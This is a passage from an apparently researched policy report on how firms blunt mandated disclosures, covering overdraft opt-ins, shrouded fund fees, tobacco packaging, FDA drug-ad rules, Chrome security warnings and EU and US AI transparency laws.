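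Banks left the notice unchanged but removed the option of doing nothing, which the default depended on. New customers had to tick one of two boxes before they could open an account, which the rule allowed. Some existing customers could not reach their online accounts until they clicked yes or no. Staff waited beside cash machines to recommend the overdraft service, and banks telephoned the people who overdrew most often.

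Banks marketed the new choice to sign up for overdraft coverage as a way to keep something customers already had. "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection", one bank wrote. A bank employee said almost everyone agreed to sign up when told that it would "keep their account exactly the way it is now". Bank forms also put "yes" first, reversing the order in the regulator's model form. Willis accuses some banks of breaking the equal-terms rule by giving customers until the end of the day to cover a shortfall only if they had signed up.

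Many people signed up for reasons that had little to do with wanting overdrafts. In a survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against such fees, almost half of those who had signed up said they did it at least partly to stop the marketing. Three in five wanted to avoid a charge for declined card purchases, although no such charge existed. Nearly two-thirds wanted to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not affect. In a 2012 survey by the Pew charity, over half of the people who had paid a fee covered by the rule did not believe they had ever signed up.

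As Willis acknowledges, this doesn't prove that people who signed up were worse off. Someone short of cash may badly want a purchase to go through. But in Pew's survey, more than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay $35.

Willis concludes that a default will not protect people when a firm strongly opposes it and can talk to them directly, especially if the choice is confusing and they have no settled preference. The legal scholar Sarin thinks an alert could work if it reached customers just before they incurred a fee, and prefers that to a ban. That timing would avoid one weakness of the overdraft notice, which people read months before they overdraw. But the bank would still send the alert, and could choose its wording unless a rule fixed it. Willis later proposed a different remedy, a rule requiring that 80% of customers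 who pay a fee knew about it when they committed themselves.

### Charging in a way the disclosure does not show

Indian mutual funds, which pool investors' money, used to recover their selling costs in two ways. An entry load comes off the investment at once, so someone who invests 100 rupees at a 6% load starts with 94. Initial issue expenses come out of the fund's value gradually. At 6% over three years, 100 rupees loses 0.0055 rupees a day, which an investor cannot distinguish from ordinary movements in the fund's value.

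In April 2006 India's financial regulator, SEBI, assigned one charging method to each type of fund. Open-end funds, which accept new money at any time, could charge only entry loads. Closed-end funds, which raise their money at launch, could charge only initial issue expenses. SEBI said the change would increase transparency. In January 2008 it reversed the closed-end rule and made new closed-end funds charge entry loads too.

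| Period | New closed-end funds | Money collected |
|---|---|---|
| 66 months before April 2006 | 2 | $0.42 billion |
| 22 months when they charged gradually | 45 | $7.6 billion |
| 20 months after January 2008 | 0 | none |

*The Impact of Shrouded Fees* (Anagol and Kim, 2010) reports that closed-end funds charged 6% on average in the middle period, while open-end funds charged 1.75%, and that the closed-end funds performed slightly worse. Advertisements for closed-end funds typically promised a zero entry load and left the fee they did charge to the later pages of the offer document. After January 2008, firms could still have charged 6% if they took it openly at the start, but none launched a fund on those terms, presumably because they expected no one to buy it.

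Anagol and Kim considered whether investors preferred to pay gradually. To prefer a 6% charge spread over three years to 1.75% at once, investors would have to discount future money by about 244% a year. That makes hidden cost the better explanation. The size of the loss is less certain. Anagol and Kim put it at roughly $500 million, but multiplying the $7.6 billion collected by the extra 4.25% gives only about $320 million.

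Salespeople probably contributed. Agents brought in 72% of the money flowing into Indian mutual funds, and observers believed they steered customers towards funds whose high fees paid their commissions. Some investors may therefore have followed this advice without weighing the fees. India later banned funds from charging distribution fees, but *On the impact of regulating commissions* (Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues, 2017) found no evidence that money stopped flowing to the funds that had relied on them. The researchers think the most plausible reason is that the industry kept paying brokers from other revenue.

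The 2008 rule worked on the product it targeted because it changed how firms could charge, without relying on investors to read anything. Anagol and Kim cannot say whether investors gained overall, since some may have moved their savings into life insurance policies whose fees were just as well hidden.

Workers in Mexico choose a private company to manage their compulsory pension savings. The companies could charge a percentage of each contribution, a percentage of the accumulated balance, or both, which made them hard to compare. The government tried to make these hidden costs visible with an official index that combined the charges into one figure. Anagol and Kim report that Duarte and Hastings found strong evidence that firms undid the reform's effects by altering their fee structures.

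For example, suppose the index assumes a worker who contributes $1,000 a year and has saved $3,000. A company that charges 10% of contributions has an index cost of $100. If it switches to charging 1% of contributions and 1.5% of the balance, its index cost falls to $55. But if its customers have saved $6,000 on average, their average cost is still $100, with $10 charged on contributions and $90 on the balance. Every figure in the index is correct, yet workers who choose the company because its index fell by 45% save nothing.

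Any such index must assume a typical customer, which companies can exploit because they know their real customers better than the regulator does. They can lower the fees that count heavily in the index and raise the ones that count lightly. Sales agents also mattered in Mexico, where Hastings and colleagues estimate, using a model, that barring agents from selling the accounts would have nearly halved what the system cost workers.

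### Disclosures that firms did not fight

Some fee and rate disclosures achieve little even without interference. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 requires American credit card bills to state the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months, and the interest this would save compared with making minimum payments. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2013), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, estimated that the notice raised the share of account holders paying exactly the 36-month amount by 0.5 percentage points, from a base of 5.7%. In a 2014 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence of a change in overall payments.

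The same law also limited some card fees directly, so the effects of disclosure and fee limits can be compared. Agarwal and colleagues used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The limits cut borrowing costs by 1.6% of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3% for people with low credit scores. In the 2014 version of the paper, they estimated savings of $11.9 billion a year and found no sign that banks made up the loss with higher interest or lent less. Fee limits can therefore remain effective despite firms' responses, at least in a market where researchers can track prices this closely.

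A small effect on real bills shows how little a standard notice may do, but not whether a better design would have done more. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested this on savings accounts. Many British savers leave their money for years in old accounts that pay very little, and a proposal in Parliament would have made banks tell them the best rate available. At the regulator's request, five banks volunteered for randomized trials with more than 124,000 customers. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

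One bank put a box comparing interest rates on the front page of customers' annual statements. Another put one on the back of a letter announcing a rate cut. The table shows the percentage of customers who moved or emptied their accounts in the comparison groups, which got no box, and how many percentage points each box changed it by.

| Content of the box | Front page | Back page |
|---|---|---|
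| No box | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| A call to action | +0.9 | – |
| The bank's own best rate | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| The bank's best rate and competitors' rates | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| Both, with a graph | +2.1 | – |

The best box on the front page more than doubled switching. No version on the back page had a measurable effect, even when the bank calculated how much the customer would gain on their own balance. Adding competitors' rates to the front-page box made it less effective than showing only the bank's own best rate, so a rule that requires more information can help customers less.

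Adams and colleagues conclude that putting the information on the last page eliminates any benefit. The two banks had different customers and sent different letters, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of placement, but a survey supports the conclusion. About 40% of respondents could not remember getting or noticing the information, and 60% to 75% of those who did had skimmed the letter or read no further than the front page. Only one customer in ten responded, and people who throw letters away may also ignore surveys, so the true figures may be higher.

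Making the switch itself easier worked best. One bank enclosed a pre-filled tear-off form that customers could return to move their money to a better account at the same bank. Well-timed reminders also helped. When an introductory rate at another bank was about to end, 40% of customers switched without a reminder. An email raised that share by 5.3 percentage points and a text message by 4.2, which gives some support to Sarin's idea of a well-timed alert. But these banks had volunteered, and an American bank earning $30 from each overdraft would have much less reason to send a clear alert.

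About 94% of customers did not switch even with the best front-page box. People who could gain more than £500 a year responded much like everyone else. Switching took about 15 minutes, and most of those who did it had expected it to be harder. Bad design cannot fully explain the low response, and Adams and colleagues doubt that any design would make disclosure work well. Still, a rule that let banks choose which page carries the box would lose most of the benefit that disclosure could achieve.

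Clear information can also fail to change investors' choices. Anagol and Kim cite an experiment in which Harvard staff chose between funds using either the full legal prospectus or the US regulator's short summary. The summary did not significantly change their choices.

### Putting the whole price first

The FTC's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, in force since 12 May 2025, addresses the kind of late-revealed fee that StubHub tested. It applies to tickets for live events and short-term lodging such as hotels and holiday rentals. A firm that displays a price must also show the total, including every mandatory fee, more prominently than other price information. Firms may leave out taxes and other government charges, shipping and optional extras, but must disclose what they left out before asking for payment. The rule does not limit the size of fees or cover how firms set their prices, which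 is the subject of newer notices about algorithmic pricing.

Sellers had a strong reason to delay. If showing the fee late raises revenue by 21%, showing it early again lowers revenue by about 17%. Within days of the rule taking effect, the FTC warned StubHub that some of its listings still did not show the total price. According to Deceptive Design, a site that documents manipulative interfaces, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., had already sued the company in August 2024, alleging hidden fees and manipulative design, including countdown timers.

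The loss should be smaller when every seller has to comply, because a ticket site that shows its full price no longer competes with rivals that look cheaper. The full price is also harder to game than Mexico's pension index. Every buyer of a particular seat pays the same mandatory fees, so the regulator doesn't have to assume a typical customer, and an inspector can check the price at checkout.

Total-price rules can't cover charges that depend on what the customer does later. A ticket seller knows all the mandatory costs at the start, but a bank can't state a total price for a current account because overdraft fees depend on how often the customer runs short. Ticket sellers and hotels can also move costs into extras that are optional in name, such as insurance, parking or a better place in the queue. US airlines have had to include mandatory fees in advertised fares since 2012, but they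 still charge separately for bags and seats. Under a total-price rule, the hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's example could still advertise its rooms at $80 and charge extra for parking.

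## What happened to warnings on cigarettes, drug advertisements and software?

Warnings compete for attention with their surroundings, which companies often control. Cigarette makers design the rest of the packet unless the law stops them. American drug companies choose the pictures and music that play while a narrator lists a medicine's risks. Google designs both the security warnings in its Chrome browser and the page around them, and the staff who test those warnings want people to obey them.

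### Cigarette packets

*The policy implementation playbook* (Matthes, Evans-Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reviews 308 articles and news items on how tobacco companies in about 50 countries responded after new tobacco laws passed. For each of three kinds of packaging rule, the table shows the share of sources that describe a given response. Plain packaging laws set the packet's colour, shape and way of opening, and let the maker add only its brand name in a standard font and position.

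| What companies did | Bans on words such as "light" (25 sources) | Health warnings (42 sources) | Plain packaging (15 sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted before the rule took effect | 24% | 10% | 53% |
| Ignored the rule | 28% | 38% | none |
| Obeyed in form only | none | 38% | none |
| Found a way around it | 64% | 45% | 80% |

These figures count publications, so they show which tactics researchers have recorded and not how common each one is.

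Companies come closest to neutralizing a disclosure when they comply in form only, which they did mostly with health warnings. Tobacco companies printed warnings in languages that most local people could not read, blurred or faded the pictures, or put them in the wrong place on the packet. In Kenya they used stickers that smokers could peel off.

Other companies kept the warning and changed the packaging around it. They used colourful sleeves in Malaysia, hard covers in Mexico, and packets that split the warning in Canada and Australia. Hwang and Cho (2019) point out in *Tobacco packaging strategies aimed at undermining graphic health warnings* that companies can use any area the warning does not fill to make the product more attractive, unless the law requires plain packaging.

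Words such as "light" and "mild" suggest a less harmful cigarette. When countries banned these words, companies replaced them with colours and words such as "smooth". Some announced the change in advance on inserts and transparent wrappers, and in Mexico they had retailers explain it, so smokers could learn which new name had replaced which old one. In the United States, companies also matched the colour names to the amount of air the filter let in.

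Britain went through the same change after the European Parliament approved a wider ban on such words in February 2014. According to *Cigarette brand diversity and price changes during the implementation of plain packaging*, makers replaced most of the banned names with colours or with new words such as "original". Players Superkings Menthol, for example, became Players Superkings Green.

Banned words such as "light" seem to attract smokers. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to 'Low alcohol'*, a systematic review that also covers tobacco, describes a study in which 397 adult smokers saw two packets of the same brand, one labelled "Light" and the other "Full flavour", and 62% said they would buy "Light". But a study of one national ban found no change in how much people smoked or how many quit. Another study found that after a ban, the share of smokers using "light" cigarettes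 fell and the share using "regular" ones rose by a comparable amount.

The bans may have changed so little because colours preserved the old meaning. But smokers may also have stayed with a familiar brand whatever its name, and studies that only compare smoking before and after a ban cannot separate the two explanations.

### What pictures and plain packets changed

More than 120 countries have adopted picture warnings. The Canadian estimate Bubb cites suggests they reduce smoking considerably, but trials with individual smokers have been less encouraging. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels* summarizes recent American trials, in which picture warnings led to more quit attempts and more people not smoking after four weeks, but made no difference to quitting after three months.

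A national estimate includes teenagers who never start smoking, whom a trial of smokers leaves out. It may also include the effects of tax rises or advertising bans from the same years, which random assignment would rule out.

Plain packaging stops companies from putting their own designs on the rest of the packet. Australia introduced it first, in December 2012. Matthes and colleagues found no reports of companies ignoring plain packaging rules or obeying them in form only. It probably helps that inspectors can easily see whether a packet is the prescribed colour. However, most early adopters were rich countries, where weak enforcement is less common, so the rule alone may not explain the lack of such reports.

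Companies turned to the features they still controlled, printing colours as words in the brand name and adding flavour capsules and recessed filters. Because British law exempted cigarillos, they sold ones that looked like cigarettes there in fully branded packs. Some packets hid the health warning when opened. Even so, the word "green" on a drab packet is much less advertising than a green packet.

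*Is Consumer Response to Plain/Standardised Tobacco Packaging Consistent with Framework Convention* reviewed 25 studies from before or around Australia's switch to plain packaging. It found that plain packets consistently made cigarettes less appealing. They also tended to make health warnings more noticeable and believable, but these results were mixed and depended on the warning's size, type and position.

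The effect on smoking itself is less certain. *Plain packaging on tobacco products in France* quotes a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, which concluded that plain packaging "may reduce smoking prevalence". Only one country had introduced it at the time of the review.

The effect of plain cigarette packets is hard to measure where smoking is already falling, as it was in Norway. According to *The Short-term Impact of Standardised Packaging on Smoking and Snus Use*, daily smoking there fell from 21% to 10% of adults between 2009 and 2018, and plain packets became compulsory only in July 2018. Smoking was already falling by about 1.2 percentage points a year. If plain packets cut it by another half a point, that would equal five months of the existing decline.

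Britain's figures have a different problem, because the reform that standardised cigarette packaging also set a minimum of 20 cigarettes per packet, partly to raise the upfront cost for young people (Buss, Kock and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of Standardised Packaging of Tobacco Products Regulations on cigarette consumption*). A simple comparison of smoking before and after the reform therefore cannot show how much of any change came from the packet's appearance.

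### Pictures and music in drug advertisements

American television advertisements for prescription drugs must state aloud the main side effects and who should not take the drug. Companies spent $4.58 billion on these advertisements in 2020. Most run for 30 to 60 seconds, only part of that time covers the risks, and viewers cannot slow the narrator down.

In 2007 Congress required companies to present the risks in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". The rule that defines those words, the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), took another 16 years, and companies had to comply from November 2024. It sets five standards:

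- The statement uses language that consumers readily understand.
- The narration of the risks is at least as easy to understand as the rest of the soundtrack.
- On television, the key words appear as text while the narrator speaks them.
- Viewers can read that text easily.
- No sound or image likely to interfere with understanding accompanies the statement.

Good evidence supports the requirement for text. In an FDA experiment, viewers understood a drug's risks better when they saw and heard the same words at the same time, and their understanding of its benefits did not suffer. One drug company found no consistent effect of such text in 2005, but its later results were similar to the FDA's.

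The evidence that cheerful pictures reduce understanding is weaker. The same FDA experiment varied how positive the images were while the narrator listed the risks. Viewers who saw strongly positive scenes understood somewhat less than those who saw mildly positive ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. For its fifth standard, the FDA relied on other research into noise, loud music and rapid scene changes. It did not ban any type of image or music outright, and it judges each advertisement separately.

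The FDA's rule leaves drug companies a lot of room. They choose the pace of the whole soundtrack, for example, so a narrator who reads everything quickly can also read the risks quickly. When commenters objected that the rule violated free speech, the FDA answered that companies keep substantial control over how they present the risks. That control helps the FDA defend the rule in court, but a company could also use it to weaken the warning.

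Two commenters suggested ways to narrow this freedom, but the final rule adopted neither. One proposed a standard format for presenting risks, which experts would keep testing. The other opposed the standard on distraction as too subjective and wanted the FDA to assess whether the audience had understood the risks.

### The crackdown of September 2025

The FDA sent few letters about drug promotion for most of the rule's first year. *FDA's Crackdown on Drug Advertising*, by ProPharma, a consultancy that advises drug companies, counts five between 1 January and 8 September 2025. ProPharma's *FDA Tightens the Reins on DTC Drug Ads* counts 61 in September alone. Of these, 38 concerned television advertisements, and about 25 cited the "clear, conspicuous, and neutral" standard, mostly because of distracting visuals. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2025)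 puts the total for the third quarter at more than 100. The rule had not changed, so the increase came from the FDA's decision to enforce it.

One of the letters concerned an advertisement for Jardiance, a diabetes drug made by Boehringer Ingelheim. In it, a man sings a jingle and dances with other people at an outdoor film night while captions and a narrator give medical information. The FDA objected to the frequent scene changes and to images such as a dog in 3D glasses and a man catching popcorn in his mouth. It also found that the size, style, contrast and position of the text made the risk information hard to read.

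The FDA based its objection on a description of the scenes and cited no test of what viewers had understood, although companies often have to run such tests on the labels of drugs they want to sell over the counter. The wider research supports treating scene changes and background music as distractions, so the objection is reasonable. But a company could reply that nobody had measured the effect of this advertisement, and that the FDA's own experiment failed to show that cheerful images do harm. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising*, several letters relied on distracting visuals alone.

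Boehringer Ingelheim received a similar letter about a second Jardiance advertisement that also featured dancing. On 1 December 2025, less than 12 weeks later, the FDA wrote that the company appeared to have dealt with the violations. That was much faster than the 17 years between the 2007 law and the compliance date, but the FDA's reply doesn't show whether viewers now understand the risks better.

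The FDA has continued to send letters in 2026. *Beyond The Fine Print*, a Life Science Leader column for drug companies, suggests that the agency increasingly considers an advertisement's overall impression, including its music and pacing, as well as whether the risks appear. Companies can also promote drugs outside advertisements. *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the gymnast Simone Biles, a paid spokesperson for the drug maker Arcutis, discussed its drug Zoryve on the morning news show and mentioned its benefits but not its risks.

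Television drug advertisements can currently give the main risks and send viewers to a website or telephone number for the rest. The FDA is considering a rule, scheduled to be proposed in December 2026, that would require a much fuller summary in the advertisement itself. Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *Coming Soon*, think this could make advertisements so long and expensive that the rule would in effect ban them. RAPS's *Experts ending adequate provision would shut down prescription drug ads* cautions that the FDA does not always keep to its timetable.

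In July 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen asked the FDA to ban drug advertising to consumers, according to its newsletter article *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*. It argued that neither new rules nor better enforcement could adequately deal with the harm the advertising causes.

### Browser warnings that the designer wants to work

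A browser shows a security warning when it cannot confirm that its connection to a website is private. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, or the site's owner may have misconfigured the site. Engineers call this an SSL warning, after the technology that encrypts the connection. Users can turn back or continue. Adherence is the share of warnings after which they turn back.

Chrome's SSL warning used to perform badly. For *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt observed more than 25 million browser warnings of several kinds. People continued past about 70% of the SSL warnings in Chrome but only a third of those in Firefox. *Experimenting at scale with google chrome's SSL warning* (2014) describes how Google's staff tried to find out why by testing six versions, shown 130,754 times. The stated aim was to reduce the number of people who continued. Copying Firefox's warning into Chrome raised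 the share of people who heeded it to 44%.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), next tested a new design. The old warning gave equal visual weight to turning back and continuing. The new one made the button for turning back bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". It also replaced technical terms with plain language, such as "Your connection is not private". To separate the effects of wording and design, the researchers randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test releases to one of four versions of the warning, each shown more than 4,000 times.

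| Wording | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone raised adherence by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The new wording and design together nearly doubled adherence. The team had originally planned a bright yellow background, but grey worked better in the test.

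Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. Among users who shared their data, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, based on more than 20 million warnings before the change and another 20 million after it.

### Does a new warning wear off?

Felt and colleagues checked whether novelty explained their result, because a new look can make people notice a warning they had learned to ignore. Adherence was still 61% in December and early January, so novelty explains little of the gain, at least over four months.

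Most Chrome users saw at most one of these warnings a month, so they had little chance to get used to them. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day may handle the packet about 600 times a month. The Chrome result is therefore weak evidence of how long a new cigarette warning would remain effective.

Tobacco regulators vary the warnings on packets to try to slow the rate at which smokers get used to them. Norwegian packets, for example, carry one of two short texts and one of fourteen longer warnings. But companies print the packets, and Matthes and colleagues cite studies of companies that failed to rotate their warnings, and other studies in which the least effective warnings seemed to appear on more packets.

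### Obeying a warning without understanding it

The new Chrome warning changed people's behavior far more than their understanding. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 survey responses to the wording of five browser warnings. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. It offered two answers, an incorrect one about malware and a correct one about a hacker reading the email. With the old Chrome wording, 37.7% answered correctly. With the new wording, 49.2% did, about what people would score by guessing.

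Respondents also overestimated the danger. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, most chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Three years later, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) noted in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* that people heeded the warnings more often, but many still did not seem to understand them.

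The Chrome warning therefore supports Bubb's argument that a disclosure can work through a quick reaction. It also has the drawback he described, because Google steers people towards turning back even when the alarm is false. The researchers could not tell how many of the alarms were real. They said they would have preferred people to understand the warning, but they could not achieve that and settled for getting people to obey it.

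### The same test with the opposite goal

If a company that earned money whenever someone continued to the website had tested the same four versions, it would have kept the old design, and 31% of people would have turned back instead of 58%. Nearly everyone who turned back did so because of the warning, since the browser would otherwise have opened the page. That choice would therefore have removed almost half of the best version's effect without breaking a rule that required only a visible warning and a way to turn back.

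Google and Amazon both compared versions on real users, but Google's team counted the people who turned back at a warning, while Amazon's Prime division counted sign-ups. Felt and colleagues at Google planned to stop their experiment if any version lowered adherence, and afterwards they declined to test the weaker designs on the general public. According to the FTC, Amazon went back to its less clear page when the clearer one reduced subscriptions.

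Google wanted Chrome's warning to work, but it was weak until the team began to test alternatives. Google also gave the preferred choice a bright button and put the other choice behind an extra click, two techniques that cookie banners use to discourage refusal. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In earlier studies, extra steps improved adherence by 2% to 15%, so the extra click probably does not account for the whole gain.

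Google had a reason not to make Chrome's warning too hard to bypass. In an earlier study, some people had asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past. Felt and colleagues therefore made "Advanced" one of only two things to click on the page, and watched Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who could not work out how to get past the warning.

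## What do AI transparency laws require, and what do they leave to the firm?

AI transparency laws mostly prescribe the message and leave its design to the firm, much as the rules on cookie banners and drug advertisements do. The broadest is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first four paragraphs each impose a duty, and the fifth sets a standard of clarity for all four. Two of the duties apply to providers, which develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the market, and two apply to deployers, which use an AI system under their own authority.

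DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules, describes a product that could trigger all four duties. A financial firm puts a realistic AI adviser with a synthetic face and voice on its website. While customers talk to it, software analyzes their expressions and tone for signs of stress. The system also writes market commentary, which the firm publishes without proper editing. If the firm bought the system, the vendor would usually owe the duties on conversation and synthetic content, while the firm would owe those on emotion recognition and published text.

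### The four duties

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design conversational systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must make explicit that the other party is not human. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks such as booking or buying, must also reveal whom it is acting for.

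This duty stays with the provider when another firm runs the chatbot. A shop that buys a chatbot for its website has no duty under paragraph 1, even though it controls the page around the chat window and earns the money from any sales.

Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. People do not see these marks. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how firms can comply. Firms that sign the code usually need to attach digitally signed data to the file and put an imperceptible watermark in the content. They must also offer a way to check for the marks, so that someone who doubts a picture can test it.

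Paragraph 3 covers systems that infer emotions from data such as faces and voices, or use such data to sort people into categories such as age groups. Deployers must tell people that the system is operating. The Commission's examples include a pop-up before a computer game and a notice at each entrance to an exhibition room. Article 50 does not require deployers to explain why they are using the system, although data protection law may.

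Paragraph 4 requires deployers to label deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The Act defines deepfakes broadly enough to include an AI-generated product image that makes the goods look better than they are. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, because nobody would think it was real.

### What "clear and distinguishable" demands

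Under paragraph 5, people must get the information in a "clear and distinguishable" manner, no later than when they first encounter the system or its output. The European Commission considers a notice clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. A notice fails if people could easily miss it under normal conditions.

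Under the guidelines, a provider cannot rely only on its terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", or a general line such as "Services on this website use AI" to tell people they are using a chatbot. It may otherwise choose any suitable technique. The Commission recommends, but does not require, placing the notice near the box where people type and using standard icons.

Firms also have some choice about when to disclose, because paragraph 5 sets a deadline but no earliest time. The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first interaction to be enough in most cases. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot says in its greeting that it is an AI, talks to a customer about their new kitchen for 20 minutes, and then recommends the most profitable table. The guidelines would probably not require a second notice unless the customer asked or seemed confused. That gap is far longer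 than the 15-second delay that made the privacy notice ineffective in Adjerid's experiment.

The Commission says reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, AI companions and conversations with children, but does not say how often they should appear. It also warns against showing so many notices that people stop seeing them, so a provider that wants fewer reminders can cite the guidelines in its defence.

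Providers do not have to test whether people notice or understand their messages. Suppose 80% of users notice a neutral reference version and 45% notice the provider's own version. The provider need not measure either figure, and the guidelines set no percentage below which a notice stops being "noticeable". The standard describes an effect on people, but an inspector would normally have to judge that effect by looking at the screen.

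### The "AI" label and its better version

The code is more specific about deepfakes and published text. It requires signatories to use an icon or label whose main element is "AI" in capital letters of equal height (Bontcheva et al.). The EU offers free icons, but firms may design their own.

The label must be recognizable at once, without a click, and stay visible long enough for people to notice it under normal conditions. On a video, it must appear at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. On written content, it can go above the text, near the headline or in a publication note at the beginning. The code doesn't set a minimum size, display time or interval. It expressly lets firms vary size, contrast, colour and typeface, as long as people can still read and recognize the label.

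A firm that tried three sizes, four levels of contrast and four corners of the screen would have 48 variants to compare, all displaying the required letters. The faintest would probably break the rule, and an inspector would have to decide how many of the others did too.

The EU tested its icons on people in several member states. All the designs were easy to notice, but those that included a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The EU therefore offers icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified", alongside a basic one reading only "AI". But the code encourages the extra word without requiring it, so a signatory can comply using the kind of label that did worse in the test. Auditors could still use the EU icon as a reference version.

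The code does not require signatories to run such a test on their own labels, or otherwise show that people can recognize AI content. Deployers that regularly publish deepfakes must check that the labels are present and correctly placed. Providers that rely on newer marking techniques must prove that software can detect their marks as well as before.

The rules for audio contain another loophole. An audio deepfake must begin with a short spoken disclaimer, in the language of the recording or in English. A Hungarian recording could open with an English sentence that many listeners do not understand, much as some tobacco companies printed warnings in languages that few local smokers could read. But the code also instructs signatories to consider their audience's language skills, so a regulator could object.

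### Content that needs no full label

A firm can also avoid the usual notice by qualifying for an exception. A chatbot needs no notice if its artificial nature is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider makes that judgement first, but the European Commission accepts it only if there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers may qualify, but a consumer help-desk chatbot does not.

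The exception for published text is much wider. AI-written articles need no label if a person has reviewed them and someone holds editorial responsibility. Correcting the spelling does not count as review, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. DLA Piper notes that the reviewer must also have the competence, time and authority to reject the text.

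It is hard to prove that a review took place. Under the code, firms without an established editorial process must describe their review procedures and name someone responsible, but they need not document the review of each article. An editor who approves 200 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is hardly a real review, but an inspector who saw only the written policy might never learn how quickly the articles were approved.

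Films, satire and other evidently creative works can carry a less intrusive disclosure, for example in the accompanying notes. Bontcheva and colleagues also mention end credits, although viewers see those only after the deepfake.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The code appeared on 10 June 2026 and the guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began on 2 August. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but this grace period did not cover the notices and labels that people see.

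The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. When the European Commission approved the text in July, its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. Its official web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers translations.

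A firm that breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two limits, so one with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

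About 190 companies and organizations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Signing is voluntary. Inspectors will focus on whether signatories have followed the code, while other firms must show that their own measures work, for instance by comparing them with the code's. An inspector who checks a signatory's label against the code will mostly be checking its letters and position, not what people notice.

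The Commission's pages on Article 50 mention no investigation or fine under it. The duties had applied for only three months when the Commission last updated its guidelines page on 5 November, so it is too early to judge how strictly authorities will enforce them.

### Companion chatbots in twelve American states

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Twelve states had passed laws on these chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027.

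All twelve laws require providers to disclose, clearly and conspicuously, that the user is talking to an AI. Some require this only at the start, while others require repeated or constant notices during long conversations. New York's law, for example, requires a notice at the start and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Several states have stricter rules for minors.

The Amazon case left the same "clear and conspicuous" standard undecided after years of investigation and litigation. A chatbot provider can therefore test many designs before any court rules on which ones are too weak. By contrast, New York law dictates the wording of the state's separate notice on personalized prices.

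Some of the chatbot laws also restrict what the product does, and a firm cannot get around those restrictions by redesigning a notice. Washington requires providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states apply that rule only to minors. Most of the laws also require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from manipulating minors into longer use, for example with points or rewards.

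Every one of these laws except Hawaii's exempts chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions, so a firm can still avoid most of them by limiting what its product does. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules on 11 August that may affect how the state enforces its law.

### California and China on synthetic content

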